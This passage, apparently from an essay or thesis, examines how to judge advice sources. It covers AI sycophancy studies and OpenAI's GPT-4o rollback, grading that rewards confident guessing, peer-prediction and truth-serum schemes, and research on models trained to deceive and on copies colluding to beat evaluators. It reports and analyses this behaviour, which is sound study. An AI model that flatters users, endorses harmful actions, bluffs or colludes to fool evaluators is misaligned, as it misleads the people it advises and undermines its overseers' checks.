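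The assistants also backed down under mild pressure. When the user said an answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The user had given no reason for the doubt, though changing an answer can be reasonable if the user is likely to know better.

To look for the cause of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and checked which features predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. But training more strongly for high reward-model scores increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Human raters also tended to prefer truthful answers, though not reliably. These mixed results fit the later theory, in which training can increase or decrease sycophancy depending on the question.

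### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, but OpenAI was more worried that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

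According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update passed OpenAI's standard automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the good results from the automated tests and the trial. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

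The trial couldn't have caught this problem, because it measured whether users liked the model, and the problem was that the model had become too focused on pleasing them. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also came from the people who had asked the questions, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in such ratings. This episode doesn't confirm their conjecture, since OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish the data behind its diagnosis.

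### Advice about personal conflicts

In March 2026, the journal *Science* published a study of how common sycophancy is and how it affects users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice, mostly from online forums
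- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which had received the verdict that they were
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or breaking the law

Human replies to the requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

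The paper's headline is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and news reports such as The Decoder's repeated it as a percentage, but the figure is almost certainly a difference of 49 percentage points. For the requests for advice, the paper's chart labels each bar with its difference from the 39% baseline. The average difference of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, whereas a 48% increase would put them at 58%. For the Reddit posts, the human baseline is 0%, and no percentage increase on zero could produce 51%. The paper's three figures of 48, 51 and 47 average 48.7, which rounds to the 49 in the headline.

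Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model in an eight-turn live chat. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing their own behaviour. The table compares the ratings of people who got the sycophantic version with those of people who got the critical one, on a scale from 1 to 7.

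| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

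Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering version. They rated the quality of its replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more, and in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to use it again. If companies train on ratings like these, they will train for more flattery.

Replacing a warm tone with a neutral, machine-like one made no detectable difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human, although they trusted it less. Labelling AI advice is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

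The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The two versions had different effects, but we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. We also can't conclude that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, because the alternative was a model instructed to condemn them. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as support.

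### What the human baseline can show

Cheng and colleagues compared the models with people because nobody can look up whether, for example, a user was right to skip a family dinner. The comparison shows that the models behave differently from those people, but not which of them gives better advice.

The people in the comparison weren't typical advisers either. Only 39 of the 3,027 human replies came from professional advice columnists, according to a preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Almost all the rest were the highest-voted or best-rated replies on Reddit. Those replies also won approval, but from bystanders, who may enjoy seeing someone told off, whereas an assistant's approval comes more often from people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong. This difference in audience may explain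 some of the gap between 39% and 87%.

The baseline is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the forum had ruled against the user. Individual readers would surely have disagreed about some of these posts, but the paper reports that its results hold with other baselines, including crowdworkers' judgements.

Looking only at posts where the user was judged to be wrong also doesn't show whether a model's verdicts are informative. A model that sides with the user in 51% of these posts might do the same in 51% of the posts where the forum supported the user, which would make its verdicts worthless as a guide to the forum's opinion. If it instead sides with the user in 95% of the posts where the forum did, its verdicts are inflated but still informative. Identifying an uninformative reviewer requires comparing the rates for good and bad cases.

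The other two percentages leave out most of the models' answers. Cheng and colleagues counted only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action, because people couldn't reliably tell implicit support from neutrality. For a typical model, that left answers to about 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. When they instead calculated clear endorsements as a share of all answers, nine of the 11 models still endorsed the user's action more often than humans did, while the other two, both small, did so less often. The general finding therefore holds, but the size of the gap depends on the method.

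The study also predates many newer models, because the researchers ran their tests between March and August 2025. They used a version of GPT-4o older than the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update can't explain the results.

### Checking the raters

If raters cause the problem, a company could try to correct for their bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the budget example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' preference, keeping agreement at 40% however strong the training was. Agreement wouldn't fall below 40%, because the penalty is meant only to stop training from increasing it. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers haven't tested their version, though they cite an earlier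 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, suggest judging the raters instead of the answers. They prove that if biased raters push the average reward towards the wrong action, a system that learns from that average will keep choosing that action, however much feedback it gets. Giving more weight to raters who agree with the majority doesn't help when most raters share the bias.

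The proposed solution is to check raters occasionally against a few facts the company can verify and to give less weight to those who get them wrong. Suppose four out of five raters are biased, and each check multiplies a biased rater's weight, relative to the honest rater's, by 0.61. After ten checks, the biased raters' share of the total weight falls from 80% to less than 3%.

This method works only if the checks detect the bias that matters. A rater might answer every question in a history quiz correctly and still reward an assistant for telling a user he was right to shout at his sister. If the quiz were the check, the method would not reduce the weight given to her biased ratings. The method is promising where sycophancy means agreeing with factual errors, but it offers less help with the personal advice that Cheng and colleagues studied.

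### Does flattery spoil stated confidence?

An assistant that tends to agree with users might still be useful if it reliably estimated how likely it was to be wrong. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, used the Brier score to test such estimates. They asked models to answer factual questions and to predict how unfinished conversations, such as negotiations, would end. They estimated the chance that each response was correct from the model's own confidence rating or from the probability it had assigned to its words.

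Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user. Wrong suggestions reduced the models' accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points in predicting conversations and by 7 to 20 points on the factual questions. Correct suggestions increased accuracy by 18 to 42 points in the conversation task and by 20 to 30 points on the factual questions, so the models were partly repeating users' opinions. Only 1.5% of the explanations that one model gave for its answers mentioned this.

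The Brier scores of the confidence estimates didn't get worse, and in the conversation task they improved even when every suggestion was wrong. Sicilia and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence estimates can warn users about sycophantic mistakes. But the improvement may instead come from the models' lower accuracy. If wrong suggestions cut a model's accuracy from 50% to 20%, the uncertainty term in the decomposition of the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the score improves even if the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

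The skill scores support this reading. When the researchers recalibrated the word probabilities in the conversation task with a standard method, the estimates had skill between about −0.2% and 1.4%, hardly better than quoting the model's average accuracy every time. Their own method, SyRoUP, also takes into account whether the user made a suggestion and how sure she claimed to be, which raised the skill to between 2% and 7%. The improvement disappeared in most of their comparisons when users' claimed confidence did not predict whether they were right.

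An applicant is safest asking for the assistant's estimate before revealing her own. The same precaution protects a manager from yes men, but it is easier with an assistant because the applicant can start a new conversation if she has already given her opinion.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The alternative to training on approval is to reward the model for correctly answering questions with known answers. This removes the incentive to flatter, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that simple grading encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence.

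Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has narrowed the founding year of a charity down to five equally likely possibilities, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so the model should always guess. Most of the popular tests that companies use to compare models award points this way, so a company that wants a high ranking has a reason to train its models to bluff.

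OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The newer model answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The older model ranks higher if only correct answers count, though it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering with a chance p of being right earns an average of:

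p − c(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being correct, is above c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, when it is above 75%. A penalty of 1 would give OpenAI's two models −4 and −51 points per 100 questions, which reverses their ranking. Whether the model answers shows only whether its confidence is above the threshold, so an applicant with a different threshold would still want to know the model's confidence.

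### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give that number. Their model answers a question and states a probability q that its answer is correct. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

y − (q − y)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

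p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by stating q = p, as with any strictly proper rule. Its reward is then p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Absurd answers can also score better than honest attempts if the penalty is weighted too heavily. If it counted double, an honest model with probability p of being right would expect a reward of 2p² − p. At p = 0.2, that is −0.12, which is worse than the zero it would get for an absurd answer with 0% confidence. A logarithmic penalty has the same defect. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any bounded proper scoring rule, but the log score is unbounded.

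They compared this reward with right-or-wrong grading on questions that require combining several facts. With right-or-wrong grading, the model was correct about 63% of the time, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.37, as we would expect if it always claimed to be certain. With the Brier term, the gap shrank to 0.03, while accuracy stayed almost the same at 62%.

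The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of this improvement came from calibration, because a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.24. The remaining 0.03 or so came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also report that calibration errors were often still large on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and that the models sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

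A company that uses this method may later train the same model on users' ratings. If users like confident answers, the earlier result about a steady reward for good news applies. An added reward of 0.1 for moving from 0% to 100% confidence would make the model overstate every probability by 5 percentage points, capped at 100%.

### Training on forecasts

Forecasting questions have outcomes that raters can't influence and that are still unknown when the model answers. A researcher collects questions such as "Will this bill pass by June?", gives the model news from before the question was settled, and asks for a probability. Once the result is known, she scores the forecast and adjusts the model to make better-scoring forecasts more likely.

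In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on the outcomes of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They report that its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of o1, a much larger OpenAI model, and better calibrated. In a simulation, betting on its forecasts returned a profit of more than 10%. Simulated profits are weaker evidence than real ones, because a real bet can move the market price.

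Outcomes are noisy feedback. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% gets a better score than one of 70%. As the comparison of Ana and Ivy showed, it can take hundreds of cases for the better forecaster's advantage to become clear. A rater can compare two answers in a minute, which is one reason companies have much more data about approval than about outcomes.

Using old questions provides more data but risks revealing the answers to the model. The result may be in its original training data, or a search tool may return an article written afterwards. Selecting the questions can also leak information. If a researcher in 2026 uses only settled questions, any question about whether a company will go bankrupt before 2035 must have the answer yes, because a no couldn't be settled yet.

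ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids these problems by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025, superforecasters did better on it than the best language model, with difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 and 0.101 respectively. That model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February, so the result is weak evidence of whether superforecasters would still be ahead of the models available in late 2026.

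## Judging sources when outcomes are missing

Checking a source against outcomes is impossible when the outcomes are missing, which can happen in four ways:

- The outcome may come late. A government that pays for medical research can wait decades for a cure.
- Other people may never see it. Only a product's owners know how often it breaks down, as Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) note in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*.
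- It may appear only if someone acts on the advice. In an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan.
- It may be undefined. No later event settles whether an essay is elegant.

Even a clear result may not show whether advice was good. An applicant who shelves a draft with a 10% chance of winning has decided well, even if it would have won. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes this point about tests of decision-making, and reports that the researchers couldn't produce a credible list of correct choices to use instead of outcomes.

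### Drafts that nobody submits

If the applicants had submitted only the 50 drafts that Ana rated at 70%, her record would show 35 wins from 50 submissions and no mistaken rejections.

A much worse reviewer could have an equally good record. Suppose Kira rates 20 drafts at 70%, and 14 of them win. She rates the other 80 at 10%, though 26 of them would win if submitted. Applicants who submit only the drafts she likes see a 70% success rate, as she predicted. They average $8,000 per draft over the whole batch, but would have averaged $10,000 by submitting everything. More years of the same policy wouldn't reveal her error, because the funder never sees the drafts she rated at 10%.

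Computer scientists call this *selective labels*. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program trained on such records estimates the wrong probability. Here, it would estimate P(win | features of the draft, reviewer approved), but the applicant wants P(win | features of the draft).

The same problem affects bail decisions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that courts can observe re-arrests only among defendants they release. A judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, so released and detained defendants with identical files may not be comparable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range. An exact answer requires assuming that the file contains everything relevant to both the decision and the outcome, and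 that every kind of defendant had some chance of release.

One partial remedy, from *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), is to compare people who apply different rules. Suppose the institute assigns each draft at random to Ana or Kira and submits it only if that reviewer likes it. About 35 of every 100 drafts assigned to Ana are submitted and win, compared with 14 of every 100 assigned to Kira. Since the assignment was random, Kira's 100 drafts should also include at least 35 potential winners. So at least 21 of the 80 she rejected, or 26%, would have won. The true figure is 32.5%, but the minimum already shows that her "10%" is too low.

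A simpler remedy is to submit a random sample of the rejected drafts. Out of 20 drafts that Ana rejected, about 2 would win, compared with 6 or 7 out of 20 that Kira rejected. Submitting a draft that Ana rejected loses $20,000 on average, so checking 20 of them costs about $400,000, or 40% of what her reviews are worth over a batch of 100.

### Test questions with known answers

When an outcome is late or hidden, people can test a source on similar questions whose answers they already know. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a well-known method for this, the *classical model*. The volcano observatory on Montserrat has long used it, and the World Health Organization used it to estimate the sources of foodborne disease.

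Experts answer the questions of interest along with some test questions from their own field. For each unknown quantity, an expert typically gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The model then scores her answers to the test questions in two ways.

*Statistical accuracy* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. When a calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below her range, nine between the bottom of the range and her middle estimate, nine between her middle estimate and the top, and one above the range. An expert with five true values in each of these four intervals scores about 0.0001.

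*Informativeness* measures how concentrated her probabilities are compared with a vague background distribution. It discourages her from stating very wide ranges to protect her accuracy.

An expert's weight in the group's combined answer is the product of her two scores, or zero if her accuracy score is below a threshold. Accuracy usually matters more than the other score, because accuracy scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands. With the best threshold, an expert can't improve her long-run expected score by misstating her beliefs.

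In 33 professional studies conducted after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting a hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Reputation was a poor way to find them. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them worked about as well as weighting them equally. In the few studies that asked experts to rank one another, the rankings were negatively correlated with performance.

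Cooke's weights produced the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison is biased in their favour, because the same test questions were used to set the weights and to score the results. A fairer method sets the weights using some of the test questions and tests them on the rest. Cooke's weights lost some accuracy under this method but still beat equal weights.

The weights therefore carry over from some test questions to others. Showing that they carry over to the questions people care about is much harder, because those answers are rarely known in time. One early study found that experts' results on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their results in their own field, so the test questions have to resemble the real ones. Testing reviewers on old grant decisions might identify those who understand the funder's panel, but not those who can tell which project will lead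 to a cure. Nearly all of the data came from people who use Cooke's method, so independent studies would be valuable.

### Scoring a report by what it predicts

When nobody has the answers even to test questions, one option is to compare raters with one another. But paying them to agree can make them lie.

In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good. Raters have a good experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the bad ones. A rater who has a bad experience should think that the product is probably bad, but that the next rater still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If a website pays her for agreeing with the next rater, she should say "good".

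*Peer prediction* instead turns her report into a forecast of the next rater's report and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she says "good", the website forecasts a 71% chance that he will say "good", and if she says "bad", it forecasts 54%. This table shows her expected Brier penalty if he reports honestly:

| Her experience | Penalty if she says "good" | Penalty if she says "bad" |
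|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.205 | 0.236 |
| Bad | 0.280 | 0.249 |

She does best by telling the truth in both cases, because the scoring rule is strictly proper and the website's forecast matches her own belief only if she reports her experience honestly. Lying increases her expected penalty by the squared gap between the two forecasts, about 0.03. The same reasoning applies to every other rater, so honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, nobody gains by lying.

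The website needs to know how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people, which it can estimate from past ratings. Raters also need to accept those estimates and have no other information about what the next rater will say. This second condition can fail on a mixed panel, where an economist may guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal and distort her report so that the forecast based on it matches her guess. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for a separate report on each aspect that might help predict someone else's opinion.

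Larger payments can compensate raters for their effort or outweigh a bribe. Suppose a restaurant offers a diner $10 to write a good review of a bad meal. Lying adds 0.031 points to her expected penalty, so she earns more by being honest only if each point is worth more than about $320.

But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to always say "good". The forecast of 71% is then always followed by "good", so each rater's penalty is only 0.083, while a rater who switched to "bad" would get 0.216. The average penalty when everyone is honest is 0.22, so raters who all just want to be nice would score better than honest ones.

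Miller and colleagues point out that if the points one rater loses in these penalties go to another rater, they can't all gain points by colluding. Colluding would still save them the trouble of trying the product.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know how common each experience is. His *Bayesian truth serum* asks each person for her own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

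The same product example shows why this can favour honesty. Raters who had a bad experience predict that 46% of people did, while those who had a good one predict 29%. If the product is bad, 55% of raters have a bad experience, but their average prediction across both groups is 39%. "Bad" is then more common than predicted, so raters who report it earn a reward. Someone who had a bad experience has reason to expect this, because she knows that people who had a good one will underestimate how many others share her view.

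Prelec's method assumes that people start with the same beliefs and update them correctly, and it guarantees an honest equilibrium only with an unlimited number of people. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) report that later versions work with as few as three. They describe the experimental evidence on this family of methods as mixed. Participants were truthful in some studies but colluded on uninformative reports in another.

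### Agreement on something irrelevant

Newer methods remove the reward for saying the same thing every time. A typical one gives a point when two raters agree about the same item and subtracts the rate at which their reports on different items match. Gao and colleagues show that raters can still earn rewards by agreeing on something irrelevant.

Suppose students grade one another's essays. Half the essays are good and half are long, but length has nothing to do with quality. The students could all follow one of three strategies:

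| Strategy | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "good" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Read carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Call long essays good | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Grading by length is easy and earns the most. Other signals that take little effort to observe would also work, such as an essay's formatting, a restaurant's decor or a film's trailer.

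Gao and colleagues prove that no payment formula can rule out students grading by length instead of quality if it uses only the students' reports and the organiser doesn't know what pattern honest reports should have. If reports about length have the same pattern as reports about quality, the formula must pay the same for both. Measuring length takes less effort than reading, so every student prefers to grade by length.

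A shared wish to please has the same effect. Suppose all the reviewers praise drafts by well-connected applicants, whom they hope to work with, and criticise the rest. Their verdicts vary from draft to draft, but they agree on every draft, so they would also earn 0.5. If three reviewers praise the same draft, an applicant can't assume it is good unless she has reason to think they responded to its quality.

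The theorem doesn't show that raters will behave this way. Students who grade independently may never settle on the same shortcut, and some will prefer to be honest. But the risk increases as they gain experience and talk to one another.

### Random checks

The organiser can check a random sample of reports against a trusted source, so that sources aren't rewarded just for agreeing on something easy to judge. In a class where students grade essays, a teaching assistant could mark some of them too. His marks can contain random errors, but they mustn't share the students' bias. If he also prefers long essays, students will still be rewarded for grading by length.

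Suppose the students earn a fixed reward when there is no check. When there is one, they earn a point for agreeing with the assistant, minus the rate at which their grades match his marks on different essays. Careful readers agree with him 80% of the time, so a check is worth 0.3 to them. Those who grade by length agree with him half the time and earn nothing from it. If reading an essay is as unpleasant as losing 0.06 points, reading is worthwhile when the chance p of a check satisfies:

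p × 0.3 ≥ 0.06

The assistant therefore has to check 20% of the essays. If length matched his marks 60% of the time, he would have to check 30%. Doubling the points at stake would halve these figures, but there is a limit to how much of a student's grade can depend on how she grades others.

It might seem that adding peer prediction would reduce the number of checks. Gao and colleagues prove that it does the opposite for all the existing methods they examined. In this example, suppose the students get the peer-prediction reward whenever there is no check. If they all read carefully, each earns 0.3 minus the 0.06 cost of reading, or 0.24. If they all grade by length, each earns 0.5 whenever there is no check. Reading becomes the better arrangement for the group only when:

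0.24 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.5

The assistant would have to check 52% of the essays instead of 20%. With checks alone, a student also has a reason to read the essays no matter what her classmates do. The paper reports that a system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

Their comparison assumes that the students will settle on whichever shared strategy earns the highest reward. If students are mostly honest, peer prediction might work with fewer checks. Random checks also need someone who can find the truth with reasonable effort, so they work better for essays and restaurants than for cures decades away.

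### Checking written reviews

Scoring a check is harder when the feedback is prose, because the organiser has to decide how well two reviews match. A language model can compare them, but a student who knows this may pad her review with guesses.

In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) grade students' reviews of an assignment with a proper scoring rule and use a language model only to read reviews. The model turns an instructor's reviews of the assignment into a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. For each point, it records whether a student's review is positive, is negative or doesn't mention it. The scoring rule treats an omission as a forecast equal to the base rate.

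Suppose the first step is correct in 80% of homework proofs. With a Brier penalty, a student who hasn't read the proof expects a penalty of 0.2 if she guesses "correct" and 0.16 if she says nothing. So she has no reason to guess, and a student who knows the answer gets no penalty for giving it.

Lu and colleagues weighted each point to match the scores that instructors had given to students' reviews. Across 22 assignments from two university algorithms classes, the resulting scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructors' scores, compared with 0.29 for an earlier version that weighted every point equally. Some of this improvement may be overfitting, because each assignment had only about 23 reviews and the rule has several adjustable numbers for each point.

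The method assumes that students either know a point or know nothing about it, so it can't reward an answer of "probably correct". It also needs an instructor's review of the same homework. It allows random checks of prose, but it measures agreement with the instructor, who may be wrong.

### Peer prediction with language models

Companies have a similar problem when an AI model answers questions that its evaluators can't. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) try to solve it with peer prediction.

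In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle that appeared on the SAT, an American college entrance test, in 1982 with the wrong answer in the key. How many times does a circle of radius 1 rotate as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. An observer can therefore use their predictions to identify the better mathematician without knowing the answer or relying on the answer key.

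In the method for language models, a separate model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after seeing another model's answer. The other model's score is:

ln P(answer | other answer) − ln P(answer)

If seeing Model A's answer raises the predicted probability of Model B's answer from 10% to 40%, Model A scores ln 4, or about 1.4.

The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than using a model with 7 billion parameters as a judge, even though the predictor had only 0.135 billion.

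Small predictors were also good at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even beyond 100 times. The proposed explanation is that a weak predictor can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more.

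The method is less reliable for judging whether individual answers are correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters achieved 0.24, so a capable judge is still better where one exists. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

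Collusion remains a problem. In a test with four copies of the same model and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the method penalised deception when one copy was deceptive but rewarded it when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, the method usually favoured honest answers, though results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

The researchers had told these copies to be deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback, and again found that small predictors worked well. Because they tested only one such model, we can't tell what would happen if most of the models had learned the same sycophantic habits. Their answers would then be easy to predict from one another.

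The honesty guarantee also assumes that the models share initial beliefs, or that there are many varied models and predictors. Even then, a model that has information no other model has may gain nothing by revealing it, because the information doesn't help predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by testing several candidates on a few questions with known answers, so their method still needs some ground truth.

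## Feedback that helps without tracking the truth

The methods described so far all look for information in a source's signals. Good's theorem supports this for feedback that someone uses to choose between acts. But feedback can also make people try harder or look again at a page they had skipped, and these effects may not depend on whether the feedback is right. They are a reason to doubt the "only" in the thesis's first claim, that a source is useful only if its signals track outcomes.

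### Praise and effort

Suppose applicants submit every draft but can first spend an extra week on it, which costs them $5,000. The week raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points for a draft in the good group and by 2 points for one in the bad group. With a prize of $100,000, that is worth $10,000 or $2,000. Tired applicants usually skip the extra week, but Cleo's "90%" cheers them all up enough to do it. In thousands of dollars per draft, they gain an average of:

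0.5 × (10 − 5) + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 1

Cleo's reviews still don't show which drafts are good, yet the applicants are better off with them. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem. The extra week of work gains $6,000 on average and costs $5,000, so a Bayesian would have worked it anyway. Cleo helps only people who would otherwise have skipped it. If the week cost $7,000, applicants who responded to the same enthusiasm would lose an average of $1,000 per draft. Ana's ratings would be better in either case, because only the applicants with good drafts would work the extra week.

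*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis of 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations, found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. This means a typical person who got feedback did better than about two-thirds of those who didn't. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse, far more than sampling error would explain.

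In a later summary of their meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi say they found no evidence that, on average, telling people about their successes works better or worse than telling them about their failures. *Well Done!*, an article about positive feedback in mental arithmetic, cites the same meta-analysis as showing that feedback on correct results works better. The original researchers' account is safer. *Well Done!* also cites studies that bear more directly on Cleo, in which people performed better after hearing that they had beaten others, even when they hadn't.

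Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, collected 435 studies of feedback in education. After they removed some implausibly large results, the mean effect was 0.48. Before that step, 17% of the effects were negative. The kind of feedback made a large difference:

| Feedback | Number of effects | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or punishments | 39 | 0.24 |
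| Right or wrong, typically with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus help with managing one's own attention, emotions or motivation | 42 | 0.99 |

Feedback's effect on motivation averaged 0.33, but 21% of the individual effects were negative. Of the negative effects, 86% came from rewards and punishments. Published articles reported larger effects than dissertations (0.49 against 0.36), so the true averages are probably lower.

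The table compares feedback that contains more or less information, not true praise with false praise, so it doesn't show that empty praise does little. Even feedback that tracks performance perfectly, such as a gold star for every correct answer, can give the pupil little information.

A defender of the first claim can reply that false praise works only on people who believe it, and that they believe it because they think it tracks something. Kluger and DeNisi's theory supports this. *Feedback in medical education* explains that when extra effort hasn't been enough, people decide whether to carry on, and also consider whether the source is credible enough to make more effort worthwhile. An experimenter has to fool each volunteer only once, but Cleo reviews drafts every year, and a 90% from her probably won't persuade applicants who have seen her table to work an extra week.

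This is a good reason to expect Cleo's influence to fade, but it doesn't show that feedback is useful only if it tracks the truth. She needs a *reputation* for tracking it, which she can have without deserving it, particularly if new applicants arrive each year. Some encouragement also seems to work without any pretence of being informative, as when a crowd cheers on marathon runners who know it cheers for everybody.

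### Positive illusions

If people benefit from false beliefs about themselves, a source that encourages those beliefs could be useful *because* it is inaccurate. In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued that most people have an inflated view of themselves, exaggerate how much control they have and are too optimistic about the future. They also argued that these "positive illusions" appear to promote qualities associated with mental health, such as happiness and the ability to care about others.

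Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, noted that the proposal had gained wide acceptance and said that its implications called for a critical evaluation. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited*, complained that these critics had concentrated on a small part of their article. They repeated that believing oneself capable helps with productive, creative work, even if the belief is somewhat illusory. A later retrospective, *Positive Illusions* (2011), lists "more illusion is better" among the misreadings of the theory and maintains that people can be unrealistically optimistic while still paying attention to reality.

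The best statistical support comes from *Self-enhancement and psychological adjustment*, a meta-analysis of 299 samples with 126,916 people. Participants with unrealistically positive views of themselves had better personal adjustment, which covers life satisfaction, mood and depression. The link held across sexes, ages and cultures, and such views also predicted later adjustment.

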